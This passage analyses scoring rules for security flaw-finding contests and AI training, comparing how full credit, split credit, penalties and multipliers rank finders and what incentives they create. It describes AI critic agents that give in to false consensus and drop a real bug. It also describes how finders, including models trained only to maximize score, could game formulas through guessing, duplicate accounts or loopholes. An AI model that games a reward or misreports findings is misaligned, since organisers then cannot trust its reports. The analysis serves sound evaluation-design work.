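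*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) offers better evidence on prompts, but its published review prompts don't use points. In its method, one agent writes code, a reviewer looks for mistakes, and a critic checks the review. The coding agent revises the code only after the reviewer and critic agree or have exchanged comments for five rounds. All the agents run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method solved 87% of 105 programming problems, compared with 77% for one agent working alone.

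The reviewer and critic together did worse than a single reviewer with no critic at reviewing other people's code. Another AI model compared the agents' comments on 100 real pull requests (proposed changes to software) with those of human reviewers. The pair had an F1 of 0.457, and the single reviewer had 0.495.

Qiu and Gill trace this to false consensus, in which the critic gives in to pressure to agree with the reviewer. In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three doubtful ones. Instead of removing the doubtful ones, the critic accepted them all and added another. In another case, the reviewer approved the code and the critic pointed out a real bug. The reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, the critic gave way, and the final review omitted the bug.

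They then changed the prompts so that the critic had to agree, cite code that contradicted the reviewer's claim, or explain why the claim needed more evidence. In the last case, the reviewer had to find code that settled the question and then keep or drop the claim. F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the five methods they compared. But they wrote the new prompts after studying failures on the same pull requests, so the gain needs a test on new ones. Valid comments that no human reviewer had made could also have counted as mistakes.

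This still suggests that a prompt's wording can matter, at least when it requires specific evidence. Wording may matter less once training begins, since the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained ended up behaving much the same under two different prompts.

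## How do the main designs rank the same participants?

Suppose a program has two high-severity flaws, H1 and H2, worth ten points each, and two medium ones, M1 and M2, worth three each. Three finders examine it.

| Finder | Real flaws reported | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| A | H1, M1, M2 | 9 |
| B | H1, M1 | 0 |
| C | H2 | 1 |

Only C found H2. A's record of 25 valid issues per hundred submissions may be fairly typical, though it looks careless. *SPECA* (2026) describes a four-week audit contest on Ethereum software that drew 366 submissions and produced 101 valid issues, or about 28 per hundred.

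### Six rules and three leaders

Each finder comes first under at least one of these rules and last under another.

| Rule | A | B | C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 10 + 3 + 3 = 16 | 10 + 3 = 13 | 10 | A |
| Split with a decay of 0.9 | 4.5 + 1.35 + 3 = 8.85 | 4.5 + 1.35 = 5.85 | 10 | C |
| Full credit, minus 2 per false claim | 16 − 18 = −2 | 13 | 10 − 2 = 8 | B |
| Full credit × accuracy multiplier | 16 × 0.684 = 10.9 | 13 × 1 = 13 | 10 × 0.9375 = 9.4 | B |
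| Unique findings only | 3 | 0 | 10 | C |
| Split with decay, minus 2 per false claim | 8.85 − 18 = −9.15 | 5.85 | 10 − 2 = 8 | C |

Full credit makes no deduction for false claims or overlap, so A wins by reporting the most. Splitting the credit puts C first because A and B share the credit for H1 and M1, while C shares nothing. An equal split without the decay also puts C first, with 9.5 for A, 6.5 for B and 10 for C.

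A deduction of more than a third of a point per false claim puts B ahead, because A made nine false claims and its lead over B was only three points before the deduction. The multiplier also favours B, but it reduces A's score by only about a third, so A stays ahead of C.

In the AI Cyber Challenge, Theori likewise led Trail of Bits until the multiplier reversed their order. The scoreboard in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Carney) shows that 44% of Theori's submissions were correct, compared with 89% for Trail of Bits. If DARPA had applied the multiplier once to each team's total instead of challenge by challenge, Theori would have scored about 205 instead of 211, but Fuzzing Brain would have scored about 160 instead of 154. Under DARPA's rule, mistakes lower a team's score most when they occur in the challenges where it earned most of its points.

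When only unique findings count, B scores zero despite making two correct reports and no mistakes. Under the last rule, C loses 2 points for its false claim, but B loses more than 7 from sharing credit. C stays ahead of B until the penalty for a false claim exceeds 4.15 points.

C's lead under splitting also depends on the severity weights. With a decay of 0.9, A overtakes C if a high-severity flaw is worth less than about 2.6 medium ones. The published rules of three platforms therefore do not all rank the same participant first.

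| Platform's rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeHawks, weights of 5 and 1 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 5 |
| Nethermind's AgentArena, weights of 16 and 8 | 19 | 11 | 16 |
| Cantina's gentler formula, weights of 10 and 3 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 10 |

Cantina's formula, which is on a different page of its documentation than the 0.9 decay, divides each finder's points by 1 + 0.8(n − 1), where n is the number of finders. Two people who find H1 therefore get 5.6 points each, instead of the 4.5 they would get with the 0.9 decay.

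If only the first report of each flaw earns points, the ranking depends on who is faster. If A reports both shared flaws first, A scores 16 and B scores 0, but if B does, A scores 3 and B scores 13.

### What the organiser gained

A and C together found every flaw, so B found no new ones. The organiser had to review ten false claims, nine of them from A.

The scores for unique findings measure what the organiser would have lost without each finder: three points' worth of flaws for A, none for B and ten for C. But they are a poor guide to whom to invite next time. Together, B and C found 23 of the 26 points' worth of flaws and made one false claim. A and C found all 26 but made ten false claims. Choosing A over B would therefore add M2, along with nine more false claims.

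That is a good trade if rejecting a false claim costs less than a third of a point. Under full credit with a deduction, A and B also swap ranks when the penalty is a third of a point, so a penalty equal to the cost of review ranks them as the organiser would. If a point is worth $500 and rejecting a false claim costs $100, the penalty is 0.2 points and A leads B by 14.2 to 13. A penalty of 2 points would make sense only if each false claim did $1,000 of damage.

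It might do that much when judges have a backlog, and Zellic says they often have hundreds or even thousands of reports to sort through. B's reports are also useful despite scoring zero, because they match two of A's twelve claims and the judge can check those first.

Scores in the AI Cyber Challenge didn't measure what each team added either, because a team earned the same points for a flaw whether or not its rivals had found it. DARPA counts 54 planted flaws that at least one team discovered. Trail of Bits (2025) reports finding 28 vulnerabilities, but its score doesn't show how many of those no other team found.

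### When the finders adapt

The rankings so far assume that the scoring rule doesn't affect what finders submit. The next table shows how each finder would probably respond if they knew the rule and wanted the highest score.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | Guesses even more | Starts guessing | Guesses, and moves to easier flaws |
| Split with decay | Keeps guessing, but in less crowded code | Looks for less obvious flaws | Keeps looking for rare flaws, and guesses |
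| Full credit, minus 2 | Tests or drops weak claims | Changes little | Tests its claims and moves to easier flaws |
| Full credit × multiplier | Avoids large batches of guesses | Adds a few guesses | Guesses cautiously and moves to easier flaws |
| Unique findings only | Skips obvious flaws, but keeps guessing | Searches elsewhere or leaves | Keeps looking for rare flaws, and guesses |
| Split with decay, minus 2 | Drops weak claims, especially about common flaws | Looks for less obvious flaws | Keeps looking for rare flaws, but tests its claims |

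B may lose its lead under a penalty if A changes what it submits. If A can tell which of its claims are weak and drops all nine false ones, it scores 16 and wins under both the deduction and the multiplier. If A is only 25% sure of every claim and can't test them, a deduction of 2 leaves high-severity claims worth submitting, but not medium-severity ones. A then stops reporting M2, which nobody else found.

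With the multiplier, B needs to be only 1.6% sure of another high-severity claim to gain from submitting it, while A needs to be 5.6% sure and C 11.5%. C's threshold is the highest, even though it made only one mistake, because that mistake is half of its record.

Results from the AI Cyber Challenge suggest that guessing improved a team's score under this rule. Zhang and colleagues report that Fuzzing Brain judged seven of the 13 security alerts, got them all right and earned 6.2 points. It submitted a verdict only when it thought an alert was genuine, so it earned nothing for the five false alerts. 42-b3yond-6ug judged all 13, got ten right and earned 9.7 points. Its penalty for the entire contest was 0.3 points.

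Penalties for inaccuracy also give rivals a reason to prove each other wrong. Trail of Bits points out that a team could use its crashing inputs to defeat other teams' patches and lower their multipliers. In the example, if C gets M1 rejected, B's score falls from 13 to 9.4, the same as C's. This incentive is useful as long as a test decides the dispute, because it exposes bad patches.

Rules for duplicates affect whether finders work together. One stated goal of Code4rena's scoring is to encourage people to form teams. With a decay of 0.9, A and B earn 14.7 points separately but 16 if they report each flaw once as a team. Under Cantina's formula, which reduces points for duplicates less, they earn 17.4 separately and 16 together. That formula would also let C, the only finder of H2, collect 11.1 points instead of 10 by reporting it from two accounts.

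Designers can't foresee every way to game a scoring formula. In the scoring guide for the AI Cyber Challenge, AIxCC (2025) told teams that it could not rule out loopholes and that exploiting them without addressing vulnerabilities would be against the spirit of the competition. This warning may restrain people who value their reputation, but it won't restrain a model trained only to maximize its score.

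### Where finders choose to search

An equal split can draw finders to the same code, as in the earlier choice between two modules. Kleinberg and Oren (2022), in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, found the same problem in a model of scientists choosing projects. When a project's credit is proportional to its importance and split equally among those who succeed, the scientists' choices are generally not the best for the community. Giving some projects disproportionately high credit can correct this. For example, two finders choosing between a ten-point flaw and a four-point one will both go for the first, because half of ten is more than four. Awarding six points for the second would lead one of them to switch.

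Awarding points only for unique findings discourages this crowding, but it can leave some code unsearched. Suppose two modules each contain a ten-point flaw, and A can search either module but B can search only the first. If A is already searching the first module, B gains nothing by joining and A gains nothing by moving, so the client learns of only one flaw. Under an equal split, B would join for five points and A would then move to the second module for ten, so the client would learn of both flaws.

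*Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017) proves that this is a trade-off. Paying for unique findings is the only sharing rule that guarantees the best arrangement of finders is a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by moving alone. But a different rule gives the best guarantee about the worst equilibrium. An organiser who can suggest where people start might therefore prefer the first rule, while one who can't has reason to prefer the second.

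Real finders also choose between programmes. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) reports that 30–40% of bug bounty submissions are duplicates, and that the risk of losing weeks of work to a faster rival has driven researchers towards new programmes and easier bugs. Treating duplicates harshly may therefore not produce more finders like C.

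### Matching the rule to the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable design | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Widest coverage | Full credit, with a penalty no higher than the cost of review | Many reports to check, and several payments for one flaw |
| Few false alarms | A fixed deduction or deposit | Uncertain findings such as M2 |
| Rare flaws | Split with decay and a modest penalty | Simplicity, and evidence from duplicates |
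| Fair ranking of skill | Full credit minus an announced penalty, on seeded flaws | The cost of planting flaws, and any reward for unexpected ones |
| Stable training signal | A limited score for each claim, with a mild bonus for rarity | Extra computation, and some pressure to explore |

An organiser who wants coverage values A's extra medium flaw and can tolerate A's mistakes. Full credit also ensures that people report obvious flaws. It is the simplest rule to explain, but the organiser can't predict the bill without a cap on payments. The organiser should also steer people towards neglected code, because the rule doesn't. In the model of Gersbach and colleagues, the most people search when the organiser spends the whole prize budget on one planted bug that every searcher is sure to find, though real searchers might then look only for that bug.

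An organiser who mainly wants to avoid false alarms should choose a deduction over the multiplier, which lets A keep 68% of its points after getting nine of twelve claims wrong. The deduction is almost as simple as full credit and reduces the review work, but it will stop some finders from reporting when they are unsure and can't run a test.

The decayed split rewards C for rare flaws without reducing B's score to zero. It requires the judge to group duplicates correctly and the platform to check identities, so it takes more work to run. Steep severity weights can strengthen the effect, but in the model of *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), experts stop looking for minor flaws once severe ones pay enough for the effort. The client would then need someone else to find M1 and M2.

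A fair ranking of skill shouldn't depend on who else enters. If B withdraws, A's score under the decayed split rises from 8.85 to 16, and A overtakes C. Full credit minus a penalty avoids this, but the size of the penalty still decides whether A or B looks more skilled, so the organiser should also publish precision and recall. A has 25% precision and 75% recall, while B has 100% precision and 50% recall. Four flaws are also far too few for a reliable ranking, since finding H2 would have put B first under full credit.

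In training, rewarding only unique findings could make the reward unstable. If every copy of a model learns to find H1, all of them stop earning points for it. They may then stop reporting it until reports of it are rare enough to earn points again. The multiplier makes the reward for one claim depend on all the others in the same submission, so the model can't easily learn which claim was the mistake.

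*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder reward for rarity. A model made eight attempts at each problem, and a larger model grouped the attempts by their general strategy. If f attempts used the same strategy, the training method multiplied its usual adjustment for each of them by 1/f^α, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 1, a correct attempt with a unique strategy has six times as much influence as each of six correct attempts that share a strategy. The weight ranges from 1/8^α to 1, so common strategies still earn something.

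The score is how often at least one of several attempts succeeded, averaged over budgets of 1 to 64 attempts. On competition mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.131 before training, 0.116 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.160 after training with the rarity weight. But on a harder set of mathematics questions with up to 256 attempts, training with the rarity weight only matched the untrained model, at 0.291.

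Nobody in this experiment was looking for flaws, and the method would need to change before it could train participants to find them. The rarity weight also applies to wrong attempts, so if four attempts make the same false claim, each gets only a quarter of the usual penalty. Organisers most need to discourage false claims that many copies of a model believe. It would be safer to apply the rarity weight only to verified findings and give every false claim the full penalty.
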